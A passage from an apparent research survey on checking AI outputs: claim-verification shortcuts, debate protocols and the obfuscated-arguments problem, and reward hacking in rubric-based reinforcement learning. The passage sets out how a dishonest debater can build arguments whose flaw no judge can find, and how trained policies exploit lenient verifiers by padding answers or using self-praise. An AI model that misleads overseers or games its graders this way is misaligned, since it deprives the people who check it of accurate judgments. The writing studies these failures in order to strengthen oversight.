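| An omission | 39% | 30–68% |
| A contradiction | 69% | 70–94% |
| An invented detail | 66% | 50–88% |

People also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations, so their real ability to spot omissions is lower than 39% suggests. Asking a model again did not help much. The verifier checked 50 explanations with an omission five times each, and found the omission at least once in only 42% of them.

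The wording of the prompt made a large difference. With a generic prompt, a model found 31% of omissions. With a prompt that listed the possible kinds of error, it found 79%. In both cases it raised false alarms on 20% of sound explanations. Part of the problem, then, is that the generic prompt didn't tell the model what to look for, which a developer can easily fix. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions raised detection to 90%, but the model then raised false alarms on half of the sound explanations.

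These were moral judgments about images, and some readers may have thought the missing premise too obvious to state. Strategy memos are probably harder to check, because every memo leaves out most of the facts, and a judge has to understand the decision about as well as the writer does to know which missing fact matters.

### A test that the usual shortcut cannot pass

Errors of scope and combination are easier to test, because the evidence that exposes them is on the page. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, studied how models check scientific claims against a clinical trial report, a table or a chart. They treat a claim as a set of constraints, meaning the separate things it asserts. Their standard is the closed-world assumption, under which a verifier should

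accept a claim only if, for every constraint, some part of the evidence supports it

VeriScore follows this rule. An open-world verifier, much like the binary reward, accepts a claim unless some of the evidence contradicts it.

Liu and colleagues suspected that models take a shortcut, which they call salient-constraint checking. The model checks only the constraint that the evidence addresses most directly, usually the main statement of the claim. If the evidence supports that constraint, the model accepts the whole claim.

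Existing benchmarks could not reveal this habit because their builders usually created false claims by changing one prominent detail, such as a number, a label or the direction of a trend. A model that checks only the most prominent constraint will find the error and reject the claim, just as a thorough model would.

To separate the two, the researchers needed false claims whose most prominent part was true. They started with a true claim and had GPT-5-mini build a graph of the reasoning behind it. The bottom layer had five observations, each a fact stated directly in the evidence. The middle layer had three statements, each combining at least two observations, and the top layer had three interpretations, each combining at least two of the middle statements. GPT-5-mini then corrupted one of the statements or interpretations, left all the observations unchanged, and wrote a new claim based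 on the damaged reasoning.

In one example, a chart shows a vision model beating a baseline by about 0.15 at one level of image noise. The false claim is that the model has that advantage at most of the noise levels on the chart. In another example, one configuration of a method has the best score in a table, but the corrupted reasoning extends that result to every configuration.

A third example comes from a breast cancer trial open only to Japanese women. The false claim is right about the disease and the tumor size but wrong that women can enroll "regardless of their geographic or ethnic background." A single line of the trial report refutes this, so the example tests whether a model checks the less prominent part of a claim rather than whether it can combine evidence. The set as a whole therefore measures a mixture of the two.

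One of the researchers checked every generated claim and discarded those that were ambiguous or accidentally true. That left 203 claims about trials, 200 about tables and 180 about charts. The next table shows the percentage of false claims each model rejected, first for the benchmark's ordinary false claims and then for the new ones.

| Model | Clinical trials | Tables | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
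| GPT-5.4 | 94.1 → 88.7 | 93.0 → 91.0 | 92.5 → 87.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.1 → 84.7 | 92.0 → 82.5 | 84.5 → 73.4 |
| o4-mini | 91.1 → 76.8 | 88.0 → 77.0 | 87.8 → 63.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.1 → 73.4 | 81.0 → 67.0 | 59.2 → 50.7 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.6 → 73.9 | 89.0 → 74.0 | 87.3 → 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6 → 82.3 | 91.5 → 83.5 | 90.6 → 76.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.6 → 86.2 | 92.5 → 89.5 | 94.8 → 83.1 |
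| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.1 → 84.7 | 90.5 → 87.5 | 91.1 → 85.9 |

All 24 comparisons show a drop. The average falls from 90% to 81% on trials, from 90% to 82% on tables and from 86% to 73% on charts. With about 200 claims in each set, a gap of two or three points could be due to chance, but the larger gaps could not. Rewriting ordinary false claims in the longer style of the new ones did not make them harder to reject, so length does not explain the drop.

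GPT-5.4 and the two Claude models look the most robust, but they also rejected many true claims. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted only 53% of the true claims about charts, and GPT-5.4 only 56%. A rough correction is to average the share of true claims a model accepts with the share of new false claims it rejects. On clinical trials, seven of the eight models then score between 80% and 85%, and GPT-4o-mini scores 72%. Most of the apparent difference between model families comes from how readily they reject any claim.

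### What telling a model to decompose achieved

Liu and colleagues gave the models the bottom layer of the graph, a list of relevant observations, and found no consistent improvement, which suggests that the models had not simply overlooked those facts. Adding the middle layer, which explains how the observations fit together, helped somewhat. Adding the top layer brought accuracy close to the maximum on trials and tables, but on charts it only brought accuracy back to where it had started. The gains on trials and tables are unsurprising because the top layer nearly gives the answer away. The result for the bottom layer matters most here because a decomposer produces roughly the same thing, a list of separate, accurate observations.

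The researchers then told Gemini 3.0 Flash to follow the closed-world rule or the open-world rule, either directly or after breaking the claim into its smallest subclaims. They compared the results by plotting the share of true claims accepted against the share of false claims accepted. Better reasoning moves a verifier toward the corner of the plot where it accepts every true claim and no false ones, while greater strictness alone moves it along a curve where it accepts fewer of both.

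All the prompts put Gemini at points along one curve. From most to least permissive, the order was

1. decomposition with the open-world rule
2. the open-world rule alone
3. no special instruction
4. the closed-world rule alone
5. decomposition with the closed-world rule

Decomposition therefore made the model more lenient under the lenient rule and stricter under the strict one. Even with the strictest prompt, Gemini rejected fewer of the new false claims than of the ordinary ones. That prompt helped it reject more false claims, but it also rejected more true ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with no special instruction, fell on the same trade-off curve.

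Liu and colleagues got a similar result when they trained Qwen3-8B on claims of this kind, both by imitation and with verifiable rewards. The model learned to reject more claims overall but did not get better at combining evidence.

Only one model received the full set of prompts, and it listed and judged the subclaims in a single response. A pipeline that runs a separate search for each subclaim might do better on facts that a model would otherwise skip, such as the nationality rule in the cancer trial. It probably wouldn't help with the chart, because every reading there is correct and the mistake lies in generalizing from one of them.

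When the researchers removed randomness from the Qwen3 models' answers, the gap on tables narrowed steadily with model size, from 59.5 points at 0.6 billion parameters to 8 points at 32 billion. Later models may well narrow it further.

### Factored cognition

Each claim in these tests has a few constraints. Alignment researchers have long been interested in much larger arguments, because a model might one day give advice that is correct for reasons no person could follow all at once.

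Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, suggested dealing with such advice by dividing the work. A person answers a hard question by delegating easier questions to assistants, who delegate easier ones still, until each task is small enough for a person to do in a few minutes. The research organization Ought studied this idea under the name factored cognition. The hypothesis is that a large part of what a model knows can be laid out as a tree of small steps, each of which a person could check, even if the whole tree is far too big for anyone to read.

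Nobody could check the whole tree, so researchers looked for ways to trust it after checking only a small part. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, one AI defends an answer and another attacks it. The attacker picks the subclaim it thinks is false, the defender splits that subclaim further, and they repeat this until they reach a claim that a human judge can settle. If each claim splits in two, 20 rounds are enough to reach any one of about a million final claims, and the judge has to check only that one.

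The method works if the attacker knows where to look. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that has written a large change to a program. A second AI, the attacker, says that one function returns the wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a single call to a library. The argument ends in a question about which version of the library is installed, which a person can answer without understanding the rest of the program.

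### A flaw that neither side can find

The early theory of debate assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power, so an honest debater could always find the flaw in a dishonest argument. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported on tests with human debaters arguing about physics problems in front of human judges. They blocked several dishonest tactics. For example, they made it harder to exploit ambiguous wording by letting a debater question a copy of its opponent that had not seen the later argument. But a dishonest debater could still build an argument so large that neither side could find the error in it. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

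Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody knows how to factor. A quick test proves that the number has factors without finding them. The dishonest debater says that it has none, and splits this into two subclaims: there is no prime factor below some number *X*, and there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one subclaim is false, but it can't say which without making progress on factoring RSA-2048. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest debater splits the range again.

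Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe in formal logic. To defend a false statement F, pick any statement A that has an even chance of being true, and assert

- A
- A implies F

The second assertion is false if A is true, and the first is false if A is false. So exactly one of them is false, and someone who cannot tell whether A is true cannot tell which. The debater can split each assertion in the same way using new uncertain statements. Each true assertion splits into two true parts, and the false one splits into one true part and one false part. After ten rounds, 1,023 of the 1,024 assertions are true, so the argument has a factual precision of 99.9% even though its conclusion is false.

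A harder problem is that honest arguments can look like obfuscated ones. Barnes and Christiano drew up honest arguments for some of their physics answers, and two of these had around 30 steps, many of them necessary, before they were half finished. A dishonest opponent could say that there was probably a mistake somewhere without being able to name it, just as an honest debater does when facing an obfuscated argument. To side with the honest debater, the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was unreasonable to expect.

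They do not think the RSA example would fool anyone in practice, because an honest debater could explain that factoring is hard, so failing to find a factor proves little. The physics arguments had no such obvious weakness, though the team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. The evidence that people can build these arguments in ordinary language therefore comes from a small number of physics problems. But the logical recipe shows that the problem is real in principle, and the recipe is not specific to physics.

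*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains why even an honest, capable model could run into the problem. The model may reach an answer by a short calculation, while the version that a person could check is too long for it to write out. Similarly, an expert may recognize a bad investment at a glance but struggle to give a beginner every step.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can establish an argument only if the argument is small enough that random checks would find a flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to overturn it. They believed that many important decisions have no argument of either kind.

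### How prover-estimator debate works

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a way around the problem in 2025. Their main theorem had an error in how it defined a stable argument. Three other researchers found and fixed the error and became coauthors on the corrected version, which came out in July 2026.

One model, the prover, makes claims and splits them into subclaims, much as a policy does when it writes a memo with reasons. The other, the estimator, only has to judge how likely each subclaim is to be true. It doesn't have to find the flaw, as the critic does in ordinary debate.

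1. The prover makes a claim, and the estimator gives the probability that it is true.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including the probabilities of their being true or false in combination.
4. A fixed rule works out what those probabilities imply for the original claim. If they imply a different figure from the estimator's first one, and the prover predicted the direction, the prover wins the difference. If it predicted the wrong direction, it loses the difference.
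5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats with that subclaim as the new claim.
6. After the last round, a human judgment of the final subclaim takes the place of the estimator's new probabilities.

Suppose the estimator gives the memo's recommendation a 20% chance of being right, then gives the reasons probabilities that together imply 90%. A prover that had called 20% too low wins 0.7 points, multiplied by a weight for that round, and the estimator loses the same amount. The prover also receives a small reward at the start, which is larger on average if the estimator agrees with its answer.

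Suppose the prover obfuscates by splitting a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither model can tell which. The estimator rates the main claim false and gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being the false one. These probabilities are consistent, so the prover gains nothing. The prover then has to pick a subclaim, which is most likely true. Because the estimator reported its uncertainty, its 90% probability that the subclaim is true is off by only 10 points. If the prover repeats this, the estimator will be off by about one point.

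Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works in general. Their soundness theorem states that, for any strategy the prover adopts, there is an estimator of limited size that keeps the prover's average reward down to

(share of questions the prover answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where *d* is the number of rounds, ρ measures how fragile an argument the protocol will tolerate, and η is a margin that a larger estimator can make as small as desired. A prover that answers 60% of questions correctly can earn at most about 60% of the reward for complete honesty. This holds even if its arguments are fragile and nobody can answer its subclaims.

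The estimator's size grows with 2^(3q), where *q* is the number of subclaims in a split. That factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the prover must split each claim into only a few subclaims. The proof also constructs the estimator with a procedure that nobody could run, since it needs the true answers. It shows that a good estimator of that size exists, but not that training would find one.

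### Stability, and what happens without it

The matching guarantee for honest provers is called completeness. If an honest prover can correctly answer its own subclaims and its way of splitting the claim is stable, it earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any estimator.

A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being judged wrongly, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of coming out wrong, however the errors are correlated.

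Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the favorable studies, or a sixth of all the studies, would have to be wrong. If errors strike a random quarter of the favorable studies, each has a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to flip, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion instead needs all of its 20 steps, one error is enough to overturn it. If that error strikes a random step, each step has only a 5% chance of being wrong but the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 20. With steps that are 99% reliable, the conclusion could be wrong up to 20% of the time in the 20-step case and up to 4% in the drug example.

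Stability matters because a dishonest estimator can respond to a correct argument the same way an honest one would respond to an obfuscated argument. Suppose all 20 steps of the prover's argument are true. The estimator can say that the conclusion is false, that exactly one step is wrong, and that it doesn't know which, so it gives each step a 95% chance of being true. These probabilities are consistent with each other, and the estimator is off by only five percentage points on any step the prover picks.

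The protocol counters this by multiplying the rewards by ρ in each round, so that catching a small error later outweighs a large loss earlier. However, the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows as ρ^d. With five rounds, a ρ of 4 requires on the order of a thousand debates, and a ρ of 20 requires about three million. Any split into *q* subclaims is stable if ρ is set as high as *q*, but the protocol is then no more efficient than checking the entire tree.

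Sometimes the prover has the right answer but can explain it efficiently only through unstable splits. Completeness then fails, and the prover loses on average even if both models have the right answer. Soundness still holds, so the protocol does not start rewarding falsehoods. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, which is fair when the protocol is used to decide whether to trust an answer. In training, however, the prover gains nothing by being right on such questions. Developers would at least be able to detect the problem, because the prover's average reward would stay below a known threshold.

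The researchers hope that important questions fall into two classes. Mathematical proofs depend on every step, but a program such as Lean can check them. Scientific conclusions often depend on a body of noisy evidence, and stable arguments are plausible there.

Strategy fits this scheme only partly. The market memo needs the license, the demand and the financing, and the plan fails if any one of them is missing. A prover could make those three conditions the top level of the argument, where ρ would be 3, and support each with evidence as robust as the drug studies, where ρ is 4. The sensitivities multiply to 12, which is much better than 31 separate claims that must all be true. But some conditions have no body of evidence behind them. The license may depend on one sentence in a regulation, and somebody has to read it. The rule for combining evidence also has to be correct. If 40 market reports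 copy their growth estimate from the same source, a majority of them can support a false figure.

### A simpler protocol with the same boundary

Some of the same researchers have since found a simpler design, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The prover splits a claim into subclaims and states whether each is true. The critic then calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those statements. If it is too sensitive, the prover loses at once. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

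Suppose the prover falsely claims that most of 99 papers support a modeling assumption, and its evidence is that two-thirds of them do. It must then be misrepresenting at least a sixth of the 99 papers, so a random pick from the ones it called favorable has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing a lie. The protocol doesn't allow the prover to argue from only 50 favorable papers, because a single lie would then be enough to change the result, and the critic might have to read all 50 to find it.

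The chance of catching a false claim is at least 1/ρ at each level, or 1/ρ^d over d levels. With three levels and a ρ of 4, that is at least one in 64, so repeating the debate a few hundred times will probably catch the false claim. The full tree, with 99 subclaims under every claim, has 970,299 endpoints. The critic doesn't need to know which subclaims are false or even suspect any.

The new protocol also has a stronger guarantee, because honesty is the best strategy for each side on every question, whatever the other side does. The earlier protocol rewards honesty only on average over many questions, and its estimator may need a strategy tailored to the particular prover. The stronger guarantee should make the new protocol easier to train.

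It still handles only the arguments that the earlier protocol could, and this limit is hard to escape. Li and colleagues prove that any protocol that can use human judgment only by asking for verdicts needs on the order of ρ^d verdicts to find a flaw reliably. A cleverer debate format will therefore not let people verify long chains of necessary steps with only a few verdicts. Progress would require knowing something about how the human judgments arise, or finding a more robust argument for the same conclusion.

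### Debate in training so far

There is little evidence on whether models learn what the theory says they should. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator, both starting from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on multiple-choice questions about long passages. The estimator learned to match larger models' verdicts on each subclaim, and the prover learned through GRPO. The models settled into uninformative behavior or exploited the estimator's weaknesses instead of becoming more truthful.

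Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way training adjusts a model, not merely to small scale, but their experiment does not establish this. A model with one billion parameters may be unable to write a useful decomposition, and before training the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. They ran at most 100 iterations and updated the prover in only one of every five. They also tested the 2025 version of the protocol. Still, their result suggests that an equilibrium that exists in theory can be hard to reach by gradient descent.

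Ordinary debate has done better. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes training on mathematics problems with rewards from a language model judge. When a single policy trained on the judge's score, the score kept rising while true accuracy rose briefly and then fell, as Gao and colleagues found with reward models. Both score and accuracy rose when two models argued before the judge. But in tests on code, logic and mathematics, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate was better than hearing from one adviser only if the judge was above a certain level of ability.

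All of these tasks have known answers, so the researchers could measure accuracy. They also involve errors that a competent opponent can often find and point out. The experiments are encouraging about the usual kind of reward hacking, but they provide little evidence about arguments whose flaws neither side can locate.

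## Rubrics: scoring an answer against a written checklist

Unlike a list of extracted subclaims, a rubric can expose an omission, because its writer decides in advance what a good answer should contain. A rubric for the market memo can include the criterion "says whether a foreign company can get a license to sell there", and a memo that never mentions licenses loses those points. The rubric catches this omission only if its writer thinks to include licenses.

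### Who writes the criteria

Clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for HealthBench, a test of 5,000 medical conversations. Few developers can pay for that much expert work, so they often have a model write the rubrics. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions and o3-mini for about 20,000 science questions. The model received each question with a reference answer, which stood in for an expert, and typically wrote seven or eight criteria. Each criterion had to be checkable by itself, without specialist knowledge, and was labelled Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall.

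One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 to avoid overcorrection. The rubric gives 5 points for using the formula, 5 for recommending about 150, and 4 for explaining why the patient should get only part of the dose at first. A judge can check all three without knowing any medicine.

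In a less reassuring chemistry example, the reference answer is one sentence stating that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. The rubric has seven criteria, so most have no support in the reference. One gives 4 points for explaining how "immulcifiers" change solubility. The word comes from the question and appears to be a garbled form of "emulsifiers". A policy would earn the points for inventing a plausible account of immulcifiers but might not for questioning the word.

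### From verdicts to a reward

Each criterion has a weight, and faults have negative weights. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compute the reward as

R = (weights of desired criteria met + sizes of the weights of faults avoided) / (sizes of all weights added together)

Here is a small rubric for the market memo, with the correct verdicts for one answer.

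| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says whether a foreign company can get a license | 5 | Met | 5 |
| Gives the cost of entry and the source of the figure | 3 | Not met (no source) | 0 |
| Compares entering the market with staying out | 2 | Met | 2 |
| Fault: treats a survey of the capital as national | −4 | Avoided | 4 |

The reward is 11/14, or 0.79. If the judge overlooks the missing source and marks the cost criterion as met, the reward becomes 14/14. The memo then scores as high as one that names its source, so GRPO no longer favors the better memo.

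Under this formula, extra content can also offset a fault. A memo that meets all three desired criteria but misuses the survey gets 10/14, while a faultless memo that settles only the license question gets 9/14. A blank page gets 4/14 because it avoids the fault.

HealthBench uses a different scale, which subtracts points for faults and divides by the desired points alone, so the memo would get 7/10. Under GRPO the choice of scale makes no difference, because switching scales multiplies every answer's score by the same factor and adds the same amount.

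### What training on rubrics achieved

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and compared three ways of using a rubric:

- **Explicit aggregation.** The judge marks each criterion and a program adds up the weights, which are 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for avoiding a Pitfall.
- **Implicit aggregation.** The judge reads the whole rubric, with its labels, and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10.
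- **A generic list.** The judge applies the same criteria to every prompt, with equal weights.

Implicit aggregation did best overall. Compared with training on a judge's 1-to-10 rating without a rubric, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The generic list did worse than rubrics written for each prompt because it missed each question's specific requirements.

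The best results came from a version that does not use the weighted formula. A judge that gives a single rating can account for things the rubric leaves out, but nobody can see which criterion produced the score.

GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers in this comparison, so the policy may have learned to write answers that this particular grader scores highly. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but more reliable, because those questions have an answer key.

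In another experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. This experiment separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
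| Clinicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer improved the plain rating by 7.8 points, and a rubric written without one improved it by 8.1. Together they added only 12.0, so they partly supply the same information. Model-written rubrics did about as well as the clinicians' own when the model had a good answer to work from, but for a strategy memo there may be no such answer.

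### Questions too vague to grade

Some prompts are too open-ended for a precise rubric. "Explain machine learning", for example, has too many good answers to list, so the criteria end up vague and judges apply them inconsistently. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore rewrites the question and the rubric together.

A model told only to make a question more specific can add details that have no basis in the original. One user had asked, roughly, what testosterone level is safe for men. The rewritten question asked for the upper limit of the normal range according to a particular medical society's 2018 guideline, which the user had never mentioned. Other rewrites cited documents that did not exist. The testosterone rubric required the exact figure and its attribution. All four of the policy's sampled answers failed all six criteria, so GRPO had no training signal.

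QUBRIC first collects answers from four stronger models and extracts their key points. It then picks one or two of these points and builds a scenario that leads to them. The testosterone question became a case about an Olympic powerlifter with a reading of 1,450 ng/dL, and the new rubric gave credit for ruling out natural causes and for considering drug use. Ten of its 13 criteria separated the four answers. A model writes the criteria by comparing a stronger model's answer with the policy's and looking for what the policy missed. A filter then keeps only the questions that the policy passes 20% to 50% of the time.

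The wording of the criteria also matters. A criterion can state what the answer should contain, as in "Explains that water expands when freezing because of hydrogen bonding," or leave the judge to work out the science, as in "Gives a scientifically accurate explanation of why water expands." Different judges agreed more often on explicit criteria, with an agreement score (Cohen's kappa) of 0.72 compared with 0.61 for the vaguer ones, though the sample had only 59 of the latter. But if the rubric's writer gets the science wrong in an explicit criterion, every judge will apply the same mistake.

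The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on the hard prompts in ArenaHard, where a judge compares answers in pairs.

| Training data | ArenaHard score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.0 |
| Original questions, with rubrics | 68.6 |
| Reworded questions | 67.1 |
| Scenarios without key points | 73.6 |
| Full QUBRIC method | 76.5 |

Training on rubrics for the original questions made the model slightly worse. The full method also raised the average score on three tests of legal, moral and narrative reasoning by 6.3 points. One of these, MuSR, has fixed answers, so its gain of 4.3 points doesn't depend on a judge. Zhang and colleagues ran each of these transfer tests only once.

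QUBRIC gets better rubrics by replacing open questions with narrow scenarios that have a settled core answer. The policy trains on these scenarios, so any improvement on the open questions people still want answered, such as whether a company should enter a market, has to come from transfer.

Even with good criteria, judges differ in how strict they are. The researchers checked 100 verdicts by hand. DeepSeek-V3.1 made 25 false acceptances and no false rejections, while Claude Sonnet 4 made 1 false acceptance and 13 false rejections. Qwen3-235B, the judge used for training, was lenient too, with 16 false acceptances and 1 false rejection. A lenient judge is risky in training because the policy keeps producing whatever the judge wrongly accepts.

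### Credit that stronger judges reject

To measure the extent of this, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with model-written rubrics, once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger and more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as their judge.

Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers on the same rubrics to provide a reference reward. Their grades did not influence the training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of the criteria in each field.

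Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training verifier now credited but had not credited at the previous check. They defined

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If new credits total 20 points and the panel unanimously rejects 8 of them, the rate is 40%. The measure is conservative because a credit doesn't count as rejected if even one judge accepts it.

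| Training verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak verifier, the proxy reward rose until the end of training. The reference reward in medicine rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by step 250 and then stopped improving. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, reached higher reference rewards, but their exploitation rates also rose by about 25 points.

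The rate can rise even if the policy isn't getting better at fooling the verifier. Once the policy has learned to meet the criteria it can meet honestly, a larger share of any new credits will be mistakes, even if the verifier makes them at random. The HealthBench scores provide a separate check, because another model, GPT-4.1, graded them on separate rubrics. With the weak verifier, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong verifier, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. The weak verifier did some damage late in training, but the policy still finished well above where it began.

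The panel is also fallible. Its members had macro-F1 scores of 79 to 81 against the verdicts of medical and science experts. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, within the panel's range, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. This gap of four to six points accompanied a very large difference in exploitation, so a developer can't assume that a slightly worse judge will produce only a slightly worse policy.

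### How the verifier goes wrong

GPT-5.4 described the cause of each of 53,447 incorrect credits, and the researchers grouped the descriptions into three kinds of cause. The examples here apply the three kinds to the market memo.

| Kind of failure | Share | Example of a false acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The memo gives the cost of entry but not the source, and the criterion requires both |
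| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The memo recommends a local partner, and the judge infers that foreign companies can't hold a license |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion asks about import licenses, and the memo discusses import taxes |

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the share of each type was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. In a third of all the errors, the criterion joined two requirements and the verifier checked only one. Writing a separate criterion for each requirement, as QUBRIC does, should prevent many of them.

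These comparisons don't prove that a verifier's quirks cause the decline, because real judges have many quirks at once. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately added a single quirk. Their proxy reward was an ordinary rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B in eight such settings, and it learned to exploit the bonus in six.

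On an instruction-following task, the policy began exploiting a bonus for particular words at about step 116, one for a rigid format at step 301 and one for self-praise at step 478. It learned to exploit a feature sooner if that feature already tended to appear in good answers. On HealthBench, ordinary rubric training raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. Wang and colleagues used a bonus of 0.5, which is larger than most natural biases, so their experiments show what such a bias can do but not how often one occurs.

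### A warning sign inside the policy

Running three leading models on every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper warning sign, which they call the self-internalization gap. The policy writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric included in its instructions. The researchers then compute how probable those same answers are under the policy with the rubric and without it:

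gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

If an answer averages −0.9 per token without the rubric and −0.6 with it, its gap is −0.3. During training, the gap moves toward zero if the policy's ordinary answers become more like those it writes when given the rubric.

In all four runs, the gap closely followed the reference reward, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak verifier, the gap peaked in mid-training and then stalled or reversed, while the proxy reward showed no sign of this. Stopping training at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13% of the best reference reward across the three policy sizes, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the proxy's peak, so the practical benefit was small in these runs.

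In the same work, before any training, the model got a reference reward of 0.75 on medical questions when it could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. Training with the weak verifier never raised the score without the rubric above about 0.38. The model could already write most of what the rubrics required, so much of what it had to learn was which criteria were likely to be on the list, and the safest approach when it can't see the list is to mention everything that might be on it.

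### When the verifier is right and the answer gets worse

A developer can pay for a stronger judge, or train one by reinforcement learning, but a judge can only apply the rubric it has. To test the rubrics themselves, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the strong verifier to the same model before training. The three panel models judged pairs of answers with and without the rubric.

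With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also rated several qualities from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

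Answers had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The self-internalization gap did not reveal this, because it kept improving until the end of the strong-verifier runs. It measures how closely the policy follows the rubric, so it cannot detect flaws in the rubric itself.

The researchers trace the problem to what the rubrics reward. In a sample of nearly 13,000 criteria, those that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing the facts a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, the share of the first kind of criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

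HealthBench's clinicians gave more weight to faults, 22.5%, and the same policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points there, instead of 1.02. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, since the questions differ as well. The imbalance may also explain why Gunjal and colleagues got the same HealthBench score, 37.2%, after removing all the Pitfall criteria. HealthBench itself mostly checks what an answer includes, so the effect of removing them would be hard to detect.

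The rubric-free comparison also has a weakness, because its prompt told the judges to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, which is roughly how the two models differ. The number of incorrect claims did rise during training. But among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the "contains something" criteria tended to make more claims and more incorrect claims, while the share of claims that were wrong was almost unrelated to how many of these criteria an answer met. The policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it said more. Whether that makes an answer worse depends partly on the reader, though few patients would want one nearly three times as long with more errors.

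A strong verifier still helped. With one, GPT-5.4's rating of overall quality fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science.

### Rubrics that reward an unsupported answer

A rubric can also reward confabulation directly. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collects 169 tasks that require a conclusion the supplied evidence can't support. One calls for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The evidence includes no trials of prevention, so an honest answer has to explain that it isn't enough to derive the number.

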